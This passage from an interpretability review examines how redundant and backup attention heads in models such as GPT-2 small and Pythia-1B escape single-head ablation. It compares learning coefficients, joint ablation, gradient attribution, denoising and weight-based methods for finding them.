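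The low resolution of these estimates is part of the reason. At $s=10$ the coefficient behaves almost like the Fisher trace, and traces always add. Suppose two heads do all their work in one shared direction, and the product of resolution and curvature is 0.1 for each. Each head then has an estimate of 0.0455 and the pair has 0.0833, only 8% less than the sum of the two. In the two-head model, where the product was 20, the shortfall was almost half. A high-resolution count for all eight heads together would be a better test, but the researchers computed that count only for single components.

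These heads also differ from the heads with additive outputs in the two-head model, whose weights stayed fully constrained. At step 32,000, the Pythia-1B heads have low Fisher traces as well, which is closer to the case of complete repair. The comparison is only suggestive, because Fisher traces fell and later rose again throughout the model.

### An average output or a bracket computation?

The large joint effect may not mean that the eight heads perform the same computation about brackets. At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues compared two ways of removing the group on a separate set of strings. Zeroing all eight heads lowered the contrast by 1.78, half of its normal value of 3.56. Replacing each head's output with its average at the same position in other strings lowered it by only 0.14, or 3.9%.

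Zeroing therefore mostly removed an average output that did not depend on the particular brackets. Later layers may rely on the heads' combined average and still work when an eighth of it is removed, but not when all of it is. Zeroing one head would then have a small effect and zeroing them all a large one, even if no head backed up another's bracket computation.

Mean replacement at step 32,000 would help decide between these explanations, but the study gives figures for the group only at the end of training. On natural text containing brackets, mean replacement of the group lowered the contrast by 1.69 and zeroing the group lowered it by 2.28, so there the heads' contribution depends much more on the particular text.

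The learning coefficient does not separate the two cases either. Ji and colleagues describe a component that writes only a position-dependent average on synthetic strings. The loss constrains the strength of that output, so the coefficient is 1/2, but mean replacement has no effect. On richer text, the same component might also carry information about the context. A positive coefficient would then be a reason to test the component on other text, but it would not show that the component does anything useful on the synthetic strings beyond supplying an average.

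### A measure for pairs

If the measures for single components miss shared work, one alternative is to measure how two components interact. Let $G(a,b)$ be the change in the model's log-odds when an experimenter multiplies two components' outputs by $1+a$ and $1+b$. The interaction curvature starts from the mixed derivative

$$H_{ab} = \left.\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial a\,\partial b}\right|_{a=b=0}$$

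$H_{ab}$ measures how changing one component alters the model's response to the other. Ji and colleagues subtract the part of $H_{ab}$ that a combination of the two separate responses could produce, then take the squared size of the remainder.

The result contains information that the Fisher matrix lacks. Adding a term proportional to $ab$ to the logits can give the interaction curvature any size, but it leaves the Fisher matrix unchanged because it affects neither the intact model's predictions nor its response to small changes in one component. In the earlier example of complete redundancy, where the gain is $a+b-ab$ and both heads work at full strength, each single measure is zero but the mixed derivative is −1, so the interaction curvature would detect the redundancy.

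In Pythia-1B, the interaction curvature recovers little of the non-additive part of joint ablation. The researchers measured both for 43 pairs of components from the circuit, 28 of them within layer 0, and for 43 control pairs matched for component type and distance between layers. Before comparing the two measures, they subtracted from the ablation result what a model with additive logits would show. The median correlation over training was between 0.14 and 0.16 for circuit pairs on three new sets of strings, and about 0.05 for controls.

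The association is probably real, since it recurred on every set of strings and its intervals stayed above zero. But a rank correlation of 0.16 corresponds to less than 3% of the variance in the ranks, and the correlation was below 0.10 for changes between adjacent checkpoints. The measure might help researchers choose which pairs to ablate, but it could not replace the ablations.

It also leaves out some kinds of redundancy. Two heads whose logit contributions simply add have no interaction curvature, even if saturation makes the effect of removing either one hard to see. Because it considers components in pairs, it could also miss an overlap that appears only when several heads are removed.

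### Natural text, units and partial ablations

The learning coefficient and single ablation agree much less on natural text containing brackets than on the synthetic task. The rank correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.16, and among the heads alone it is −0.18. The test used only 177 closing brackets, and Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for this text.

The correlations also depend on how the weight changes are scaled. Changing every weight by the same absolute amount, instead of by a fraction of its typical size, raised the correlations to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. Neither scaling is clearly right, so the correlation of 0.64 is not a fixed property of the model.

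The researchers also weakened each component's output by as little as 1% instead of removing it. If self-repair by backups that respond only to large losses caused most of the disagreement, the learning coefficient should agree better with these partial ablations. On natural text, the correlation was 0.19 at 1% and 0.16 at full strength. On synthetic strings, it stayed near 0.64 at every strength. The disagreement therefore seems to come mainly from the directions of the changes rather than their size.

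The study covers a single model and does not test a known backup in a later layer, because the redundant heads are all in layer 0. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports a possible sign of later compensation in Pythia-1B on natural text. Ablating a group of heads changed the loss very little but sharply lowered the correct token's logit, and the two measures of damage differed by a factor of 25. The paper infers that later layers reconstruct the missing information. However, an ablation that lowers all the logits equally would also leave the loss unchanged, without any reconstruction.

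### How far sampling moves the weights

Ji and colleagues also criticise the usual way of estimating learning coefficients. They ran the standard sampler on Pythia-1B with common settings (160 steps and a pull of $\gamma = 100$ towards the trained weights). The weights moved away from their starting values by about three times their typical size. In all 48 runs, the model's final predictions were no longer close to the original ones.

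The sampler also trained the model slightly on the strings it was using. The loss often fell below its starting value, which made at least 21 of the 24 learning coefficient estimates negative, although a true learning coefficient cannot be negative.

Strengthening the pull enough to keep the weights within 5% of their typical size would take a $\gamma$ of about 700,000, and the pull would then overwhelm the loss's influence on the draws. Ji and colleagues instead chose small random changes directly and rejected any that altered the predictions too much. But draws that the loss hardly influences are enough to measure the Fisher trace, and Ji and colleagues' own low-resolution estimates rely on such draws. Strong localization is therefore more of an obstacle to counting constrained directions than to making a useful measurement.

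Earlier work offers partial answers, though all of it predates the criticism. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) sampled the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 with a pull of 50,000, strong enough to keep even an otherwise unconstrained weight within about 0.004 of its trained value. They used the resulting susceptibilities to reweight the data for a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them. The retrained model was 14.2 percentage points more accurate on test items where the wrong answer had the more appealing style. Tightly localized sampling can evidently provide useful information about training data, but the experiment did not examine individual heads.

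Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated coefficients for whole Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a sampler that adapts its step size to each weight, which Ji and colleagues did not test. As a check, they rounded the weights to a limited number of values and found how many values each checkpoint needed to keep the rise in loss below 0.5. This number rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient ($R^2 = 0.98$).

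This is the best defence of the usual estimates, but it has the same weakness as the Fisher trace results. Both quantities generally increase during training, so a shared trend could account for much of the fit. The fits also leave out some checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues consider the estimates unrealistic in absolute terms because the values are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights.

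The strength of the pull also directly affects the result. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the estimate for a single trained model varied steadily with the logarithm of $\gamma$. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that no theorem yet explains why the sampler recovers the right values in networks where those values are known.

In Pythia-1B, even the far-ranging sampler's estimates correlated with the model's internal representation of the distance to the last unclosed bracket. The adjusted correlation was 0.46, higher than for any local measure. The correlation for changes between adjacent checkpoints was only 0.02, so the estimates followed the slow trend over training but did not show when the representation formed.

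Ji and colleagues did not test the two-layer transformer. The pull of 200 in those experiments would let an unconstrained weight drift by about 0.07. Whether that is too far depends on how large that model's weights typically are. Repeating the measurements with a stronger pull would show whether the heads keep their ranking.

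## Interventions that can see redundant heads

When Ji and colleagues ablated the layer-0 heads of Pythia-1B together, they found a large effect that had not shown up in single ablations. Some of the disagreement between ablation and developmental measures may therefore come only from removing heads one at a time, and a better intervention could remove it. Apart from that joint ablation, the studies of such interventions don't compare their results with a learning coefficient or a susceptibility. The best available test is whether an intervention finds heads whose role is already known, such as the name movers and backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

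### Freezing the later components

One remedy is to measure a head's direct effect with later components frozen, so that they cannot repair the loss. This shows each name mover's full contribution to the logit difference, most of which single ablation hides. A single forward pass gives the direct contribution of every head.

But direct effects miss heads that act through other heads, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP*. The S-inhibition heads work by steering the name movers, so their main influence disappears when the name movers are frozen. A head's output at an earlier token position also has no direct effect, because the model predicts the next token from the final position alone. On a prompt about a city and its country, Kramár and colleagues found that the median ratio of direct to total effect was zero across all MLP neurons and token positions in Pythia-12B.

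Freezing also credits a layer with contributions that later MLPs normally erase, and it shows a backup head only at its small intact strength.

### Removing heads together

Joint ablation includes indirect effects and can reveal redundancy, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with group size. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. At a thousand measurements a second, testing the pairs would take ten seconds and the triples eight minutes. The three name movers and eight backups form a group of 11, and testing all of the about 9 quadrillion groups of that size would take roughly 300,000 years at that rate.

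Greedy search removes one component or connection at a time and lets the removals accumulate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a greedy method called ACDC, which works backwards from the output through the connections between components. It removes each connection in turn and restores it only if the predictions change by more than a set threshold. The number of tests grows only with the number of connections.

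The order of the search matters because each removal changes the network used for the next test. Suppose either head A or head B is enough for a task. If the search starts with A, removing it does no harm, so A stays out. Removing B then destroys the output, so the search keeps B. If the search starts with B, it keeps A instead. Either way the search finds one of the two heads, while single ablation finds neither.

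With more heads, the threshold matters too. In the earlier example of ten heads that each supply a tenth of the signal, removing them one after another raises the loss by 0.01, then by a further 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and so on. A search with a threshold of 0.06 discards the first three heads it tests and keeps the other seven. Because all ten contribute equally, which three are discarded depends only on the order of testing. Repeating the search in different orders and pooling the results would recover all ten, but would take several times as much compute.

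Another approach, used by Kramár and colleagues, is to remove each component with probability $p$ and compare the average damage when a given head is removed with the average when it is kept. They want to estimate the effect of removing that head alone, so they treat any influence from other components as bias. If components interact only in pairs, this bias is $p$ times the sum of the head's interactions with all other components.

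This bias is useful for redundant heads. If two heads share a job, and removing one raises the loss by 0.25 while removing both raises it by 1, the interaction is the 0.5 beyond the sum of their separate effects. With $p = 0.5$, each head's score rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so the two scores add up to the joint effect. But removing half of all components in a real model would probably destroy most behaviour. With $p = 0.1$, the three name movers would all be removed in only one draw in a thousand, so the backups' full response would rarely appear.

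### Removing a known group first

Gong and colleagues avoid the search over combinations by starting from a group that the researcher already knows. Their method, conditional co-ablation, is the ranking by growth in ablation effect that recovered the IOI backups. If $S$ is the known group and $z_M$ stands for the logits after removing a set $M$, the score of another head $u$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}})$$

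where $\mathcal{E}$ measures how strongly a change in the logits affects the predicted probabilities. For the 141 heads other than the name movers, this takes 284 evaluations.

Ranking heads only by their effect after the knockout puts a random backup above a random other head 76% of the time. Subtracting their effect before the knockout raises this to 94%, and holding the final and intermediate normalization factors at their original values raises it to 98%. The top of the ranking is less accurate, with an average precision of 0.56, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.06 for a random one. Some of the apparent errors may be real backups missing from the published list.

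The eight highest-scoring heads account for much of the repair. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze these eight at their intact outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight documented backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. The method is much weaker on other groups of heads. Across 12 tests covering four mechanisms, its scores agreed with the measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was 0.12.

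Gong and colleagues also prove that the change in a head's effect on the logits contains every interaction between that head and the removed group. With three name movers removed, each candidate backup head has seven such interactions: three with a single name mover, three with a pair, and one with all three. The method measures only their sum, so it does not show which name mover a backup compensates for.

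A second proof shows why some measurement after a removal is needed to tell a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant head. In the intact model, the two can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, in which case no score built from those quantities can distinguish them. The proof does not cover learning coefficients, but the switched backup in the two-head model had a coefficient of zero for a similar reason.

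The main limitation of removing heads as a group is that the researcher must choose the group. This is easy when a few heads clearly contribute the most, but when many heads contribute equally to the same function, none stands out as a starting point.

The smallest number of heads that must be ablated together to destroy a capability probably varies with the model and the stage of training. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that it grows from one or two in small models or early checkpoints to three in large models or late ones. The paper recommends ablating single heads soon after a capability appears, before redundant copies form. This advice would not have worked for the layer-0 heads of Pythia-1B, where single ablations revealed much more at the end of training than in the middle.

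Not every circuit has a detectable backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections of the circuit it had found for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, and searched again. In all four models, the new search recovered almost none of the behaviour. This rules out a strong, compact and independent backup that the search method could detect. But a backup head that needs the same early connections as the original circuit would fail along with it, so removing the whole circuit is a poor test for backups of its last step.

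### Gradients and effects that cancel

Joint ablation is even less practical for small components. A prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla 70B about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position. Attribution patching replaces all the separate ablations with an estimate from the gradient:

$$\hat I = (a_{\text{noise}} - a_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

Here $a_{\text{clean}}$ is a component's activation on the original prompt, $a_{\text{noise}}$ is its activation on a contrasting prompt, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component.

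Self-repair makes this gradient-based estimate sensitive to small errors, because the direct effect and the repair nearly cancel. Suppose replacing a head's output would change a logit by −1.0 directly, and a later layer restores 0.9, for a total effect of −0.1. If the gradient overstates the repair by 10%, it predicts 0.99 of repair and a total effect of −0.01, a tenth of the true size.

Kramár and colleagues correct for this with a method they call GradDrop. They compute the gradient once for each layer, each time blocking every path that runs through that layer. They then add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, blocking the repairing layer leaves only the direct effect, so the estimate for the example becomes −1.0. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten layers leaves −0.01. The combined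 score is

$$\frac{1.0 + 0 + 10 \times 0.01}{11} = 0.10$$

The opposing effects no longer cancel out, because one of the 12 estimates leaves out the repair. The score happens to equal the true total effect with these numbers. In a 32-layer model, the same head would score 0.04, because the one informative estimate would be averaged with more uninformative ones.

In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues examined three neurons that the plain gradient had badly underrated and GradDrop ranked much higher. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as the cancellation explanation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation varies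 between prompts.

GradDrop mainly removes a disagreement between the gradient and ablation. Kramár and colleagues treat the ablation effect as the correct answer, and suggest only that GradDrop may partly offset what ablation misses. On the IOI backups, GradDrop ranks a random backup above a random other head 67% of the time, little better than the 60% for single-head ablation. When Gong and colleagues computed a version of the gradient score before and after removing the name movers and ranked heads by the difference, the figure rose to 94%. Removing the name movers therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and using the gradient only reduces the compute needed.

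In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found another form of compensation, which occurs inside a single attention head. A head gives each earlier position a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose two positions hold the same information and have a weight of 0.5 each. If an experimenter suppresses one score, the softmax moves its weight to the other position and the head's output stays the same. The output changes only if the experimenter suppresses both scores. Components that help the head find those positions therefore look unimportant.

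The same thing happens to the gradient. If $s_k$ is the weight on position $k$ and $g_k$ is the effect of that weight on the output, the gradient for the score of position $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Positions with the same information have equal values of $g$, so their terms vanish. Edin and colleagues flatten the weights during the backward pass, which makes positions with different information count for more. If two positions with the same information each have a weight of 0.495 and a third with different information has 0.01, doubling the softmax temperature more than triples the gradient for the first two.

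Together with two other corrections, one of which holds normalization fixed, this raised the average score on a circuit-finding benchmark to 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best of the other methods that were tested on every task. On a second metric, the new method was comparable to existing ones, and on the IOI task in GPT-2 it did slightly worse than patching every connection in turn (2.24 against 2.30). However, the new method needs only one backward pass for the attribution. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes a change always affects all the matching positions at once, which may be false for a particular head.

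### Removing parts and restoring parts

Another remedy changes the starting point instead of the number of heads. In noising, the experimenter runs the model on the original prompt and inserts activations from a corrupted prompt, one component at a time. In denoising, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and restores original activations. Chen and colleagues use a toy model to show why the two find different heads. Head A outputs 1, head B outputs 1 or 1.5, and a later unit combines them:

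| Combination | Both present | A removed | Neither present | Only A restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

If either of two heads, A or B, is enough to produce the output (an OR), removing A alone changes nothing. Restoring either head to a run with neither brings back the full output, so denoising finds both. If the output needs both heads (an AND), removing either one eliminates it, but restoring only one has no effect, so ablation finds both heads and denoising misses them. If the heads' contributions add up, both methods work.

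Saturation gives the same pattern. In the earlier example, two heads each add 4 to the correct token's margin. Removing one raises the loss by only 0.018, but restoring one after both have been removed lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.018.

Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and compare the results. They label connections that only denoising finds as OR, those that only noising finds as AND, and those that both find as additive. This takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary search. In GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuits hurt performance on three tasks more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising, as one would expect if the combined circuits left fewer substitutes behind. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, two ACDC runs differed on average by about 22 more connections with noising alone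 than with the combined method.

The OR combinations almost always joined components with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, which supports interpreting them as redundancy. But the number of ORs depends heavily on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three types, while two other methods found far fewer ORs. The labels also rest on the assumption that the noising and denoising circuits should have the same number of connections. If one is larger, the comparison mislabels some additive connections. The combined circuits are more complete than ordinary ones, but Chen and colleagues concede that they reproduce the model's behaviour no better.

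Denoising has a more serious limitation with backup heads. It restores a head's activation from the original prompt, where a dormant backup does little because the name movers are working. Denoising therefore works well for heads that share work in the intact model, but poorly for heads that start working only after other heads are disabled.

### Two ways for a cause to escape detection

Single ablation relies on what lawyers call the but-for test, which counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that researchers inherit two known failures of this test. One is overdetermination, as when Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it. The other is preemption, as when Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but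 Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

Parallel redundancy looks like overdetermination, and Mueller classifies backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption. Mueller adds that ablation would find the preempting component and miss only its backup. The rock example suggests that ablation would miss the preempting component too, because Billy's rock breaks the bottle if Suzy does not throw. Ablating a single name mover has a visible effect only because self-repair is incomplete.

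*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a test that handles both cases. An event is a cause if changing it would change the outcome while some set of other facts stays as it actually was. In the preemption case, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. Freezing later components applies the same reasoning by keeping the backup inactive, as it actually was.

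Freezing does not help with overdetermination. In Halpern's example, lightning and a dropped match both start a forest fire, and either would have been enough. Holding other facts fixed cannot make the fire depend on the lightning alone. Preventing the fire requires changing both, so by this definition the two together are the cause and each is part of it. The corresponding experiment for redundant heads is to ablate them jointly.

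Preemption only partly describes real heads. It requires the backup to be inactive while the first head is active, but the IOI backups already contribute to the logit difference in the intact model. That contribution is parallel to the first head's, and only the increase after the knockout fits preemption. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 fit even less well, since their outputs cannot respond to the knockout.

Whether parallel heads overdetermine a result also depends on how one describes the result. Two heads that each add 4 to a margin overdetermine the fact that the model ranks the right token first, but not the margin of 8, because each makes a separate difference to the margin. Mueller notes that causes in neural networks are usually additive in this way, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

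Later evidence comes closer. Oskin searched for small sets of components that can produce a prediction alone. For half of the predictions where one step of the search succeeded, there was more than one such set. This shows that alternatives exist, but a set that works alone may be inactive in the intact model. Edin and colleagues found between 65 and 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset, in which two attention positions held matching information. Even these cases are mixed, because both positions contribute in the intact model, but one gains weight when the other loses it.

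Halpern's definition also suggests freezing some components but not others. To measure an S-inhibition head, one could freeze the components that compensate for it and let the name movers respond. But the definition requires only that a suitable set to freeze exists, and does not say how to find it. In GPT-2 small, 48 heads are in layers after layer 7, so for a layer-7 head there are about 280 trillion possible sets of later heads to freeze.

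Erasure resembles a known problem for the definition of causation, and it fits neither preemption nor overdetermination. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If the poison is held fixed and the antidote removed, the victim dies, so by the definition the antidote caused the survival. Most people would disagree, because without the antidote there would have been no poison.

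When a later MLP fully cancels an attention layer's output, the attention layer is in the same position as the bodyguard. If we freeze the MLP and remove the attention layer, the MLP still subtracts a signal that is no longer there, so the attention layer seems to matter a great deal. Halpern handles this by adding a judgment about which situations are normal. For a language model, that would mean checking whether the frozen combination of activations ever occurs on real text.

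## Heads with a developmental signal and no ablation effect

In the two-head model, a switched-off head has the same learning coefficient as the head that performs the whole computation. Real models probably also contain heads that score high on a developmental measure and low on ablation. On natural text in Pythia-1B, the two measures' rankings of the heads had a weak negative correlation. Ji and colleagues did not establish what the heads with a high coefficient and a small ablation effect do.

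A developmental signal with no ablation effect has four possible explanations. Other components may repair the damage or take over the head's work when it is ablated. The head may work only on a kind of text that is rare in the test data. It may have had a role earlier in training that has since moved to another head. Or it may never have had a role. Ablation underestimates the head's importance in the first two cases but is accurate for the final model in the last two.

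A developmental signal can be either a high score at the final checkpoint or a distinctive curve over training. The final score depends only on the final weights, but the curve also reflects what the head did earlier, so it can pick out a head whose function has since moved to other parts of the model.

### Roles that move during training

In the two-layer transformer, Wang and colleagues saw a role pass from one head to another. At step 8,500, head 0:0 seemed responsible for predicting "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 had this role, although it had shown no sign of involvement earlier, at step 8,500. Head 0:0 still predicted "ago" only where it completes a word, as in "Santiago" or "archipelago".

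The function of head 0:7 changed more completely. At step 8,500, it helped predict three-token sequences such as those that spell "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". It also helped predict "than" after "more", a function that head 1:1 later took over. By the end of training, the three-token sequences no longer appeared among the tokens most affected by removing head 0:7. An automatic test matched 23% of those tokens to bracket patterns, compared with 98% for the bracket head 1:5, and manual inspection found others that the test missed.

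Wang and colleagues found these changes by repeating the same ablation at two checkpoints, without using a developmental measure in its place. Ablation can therefore detect a role that has moved if the researcher also ablates earlier checkpoints.

The evidence for the moves is good but not conclusive. A phrase can drop off a head's list of most affected tokens because the head has come to matter more for other tokens. Self-repair is also possible, because head 1:0 is in the later layer and can respond to the loss of 0:0. If 0:0 could still predict "ago" and 1:0 made up for its absence, ablating 0:0 alone would do as little damage as if the role had moved. Ablating both heads at the end of training would help to tell these two cases apart. If the role has moved, removing 0:0 in addition to 1:0 should hardly raise the loss on "ago".

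A curve over training can show when a head gained and lost a role, which ablating the final model cannot. The curve becomes misleading when a researcher uses it to describe the final model. For example, when Wang and colleagues sorted the layer 0 heads into two groups by their learning-coefficient curves, head 0:0 was grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads instead of the other multigram heads, probably because it attended to spaces early in training.

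Whole models can also abandon an earlier way of solving a task. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to infer a linear rule from example pairs of inputs and outputs. They drew the rules from a fixed set. A model can solve this task with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any rule, or by memorizing the rules in the set. With sets of intermediate size, the models first behaved much like ridge regression and then shifted towards memorization, so their error on unfamiliar rules fell and later rose.

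Carroll and colleagues explain the shift as a changing trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Early in training, a simple solution is favored despite its slightly higher loss, and later a more complex and accurate one replaces it. Their measurements of the local learning coefficient support this account. If ablating the final model showed no sign of ridge regression, the earlier solution, that result would be correct. They studied whole models, so their results don't show whether the heads that implemented ridge regression became idle or took on a new function.

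### Heads that are dormant on some text

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere. In many models such heads attend mostly to the first token, where their value vector (the information they would copy from that position) is close to zero. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) calls a head dormant on a token if it adds very little to the residual stream there and active if it adds a lot, so one head can be dormant on some tokens and active on others.

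In Llama 2 7B, for example, zeroing the output of head 16.25 hardly changes the loss on Wikipedia text, where the head attends to the first token, but significantly raises the loss on GitHub code, where it attends elsewhere. A researcher who ablated the head only on Wikipedia text would conclude that it was inactive. Guo and colleagues report that the activity of many other heads also depends on context, and they chose this one because the conditions under which it is active are easy to interpret.

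Guo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a transformer with one head and one MLP. The model had to predict the next character from the current one, except after "t", "e" or a space, when it had to repeat the character before that one. The head learned the copying and the MLP learned the rest. Removing the head ruined the copying and left the other predictions unchanged. When they replaced the attention softmax with a function that allows every weight to be zero, the attention sink did not form.

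The softmax model was nearly optimal after about 1,000 steps, but long afterwards its attention to the start token (the sink) kept increasing and that token's value vector kept shrinking. In OLMo 7B, the value vectors of the sink tokens in layer 24 likewise shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, after the heads' attention had already settled mostly on those tokens. Steady change in a head's weights is therefore weak evidence that the head is acquiring a role.

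### How tightly the loss constrains a dormant head

Guo and colleagues also analysed a simplified version of their small model, in which one can calculate a dormant head's learning coefficient. On a character $v$ that does not call for copying, the head adds this vector to the logits:

$$o_v = \frac{e^{\alpha_v}\beta + h}{e^{\alpha_v} + n}$$

Here $\alpha_v$ sets how strongly the head attends to the start token, $\beta$ is what it writes when it attends there, and $h$ is the total it would write from the $n$ ordinary characters before. The MLP already predicts the next character correctly, so the head can only do harm unless it adds the same amount to every logit, which changes no probability. The loss is lowest when

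$$\alpha_v = \alpha \ \text{ for every } v, \qquad \beta = c\,\mathbf{1} - e^{-\alpha}h$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and only the numbers $\alpha$ and $c$ are free.

The model has 64 characters, three of which call for copying. This leaves 61 attention strengths, one for each of the other characters, and $\beta$ has 64 entries, for a total of 125 directions. Two of these leave the loss unchanged. If any character can follow any other, the loss rises quadratically in the remaining 123, and the coefficient is 61.5 out of a possible 62.5. On those 61 characters, however, the head doesn't affect any prediction, so ablating it changes nothing.

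About half of this coefficient comes from the head's job on other characters. A head with nothing to copy would have $h = 0$, so its attention strengths would not affect its coefficient, which would be 31.5. The exact coefficient could therefore distinguish a dormant specialist from a head with no job.

A finite-resolution estimate may not distinguish the two heads once the sink is strong. The curvature in each attention strength is proportional to $1/(e^{\alpha}+n)^2$, so raising the attention on the start token from 90% to 99% reduces the curvature a hundredfold. The estimates for both heads then approach a value of at most 31.5. During training, a dormant specialist's estimate could fall as its sink grew, even though its predictions stayed the same.

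The calculation covers a very simple head on text that never requires copying, and a real head has far more weights. But it still gives a reason to expect overcounting in trained models. A dormant head can avoid doing harm only if its attention and value weights stay close to particular settings, and those constraints add to the learning coefficient even if the head contributes nothing.

### How many heads a model can lose at once

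Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested how many heads are inactive at the same time. They scored every head in 14 models by six properties:

- the average attention on the first token
- how concentrated the attention is
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all the value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
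- the average length of its output over all tokens

They used each score both raw and relative to the average for the head's layer, which gave 12 definitions of inactivity. For each input, they simultaneously zeroed all heads with scores beyond a chosen threshold and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions.

When heads were chosen by their attention on the first token, just under 5% on average could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. With the best of the other 11 criteria for each model, the average was 12%, ranging from 6% in one Qwen2.5 model to 21% in one OLMo 2 model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 17%, or about 175 of its 1,024 heads. Choosing the best criterion separately for each model somewhat inflates the 12% average. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when one answer option overtakes another,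 whereas loss also changes with smaller shifts in probability.

The average length of a head's output relative to its layer was the best definition in eight of the 14 models. This makes sense because a head can attend to the first token and still write something useful, or attend to several tokens whose value vectors are all small.

If removing the heads together has no effect, it is unlikely that they were covering for one another. The remaining heads could still have covered for them, but a head that writes almost nothing leaves little to replace. Measuring a head's output can therefore save researchers much of the search for substitutes. A head with low output could still be a backup that writes little until another head fails.

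Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected the heads afresh for each input, so the 12% does not estimate how many heads are idle on all text. Inactivity under the attention definition also depended strongly on the dataset. In one OLMo 2 model, this definition flagged more than 60% of the heads in layer 23 on MMLU, but mostly flagged heads in early layers on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Under the output definition, the share of inactive heads in each layer was similar on three datasets, though they may not have been the same heads each time.

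Neither Guo and colleagues nor Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report a learning coefficient or a susceptibility for these heads, so their studies don't test the charge of overcounting. Head 16.25 would be a good test case. A high refined coefficient on Wikipedia text would mean that the measure counts constraints on a head that contributes almost nothing to predicting that text. If the coefficient were instead low on Wikipedia and high on code, it would vary with the head's use, much as ablation effects do.

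### Reading a head's role from its weights

Another way to check an apparently idle head is to see whether its weights encode a recognizable operation. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* does this with MAPS, the weights-only method that recognized the name movers in GPT-2 small. MAPS represents a head as a table of token pairs:

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

$E$ is the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output weights, and $U$ turns vectors into logits. Each entry of $M$ estimates how strongly the head would promote one token if it attended to another. The name-copying score is the share of names for which the head promotes the same name above every other token. A head with a score of at least 15% counts as a name copier.

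MAPS rarely assigns an operation by chance. It assigned at least one of the 18 operations tested to 250 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, but to only five of 1,200 random matrices with similar statistics.

In GPT-2 small, MAPS finds 21 name copiers besides the three name movers, including six of the eight backup name movers. It misses one backup that copies names and one that works as a negative mover, presumably head 9.7, the only backup that the appendix of *Interpretability in the Wild* describes as writing negatively. MAPS is still much better at finding backups than single ablation, which put none of the eight in its top 20. MAPS also labels the two negative name movers as heads that suppress names.

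The other 15 name copiers are not in the published circuit. They may copy names on other kinds of text, or they may be further backups. Their scores closely matched what the heads promoted on a simple prompt ending in a name (correlation 0.94), so the labels are probably accurate about what these heads can write. However, MAPS does not use the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, so it can label a head a name copier even if the head never attends to a name.

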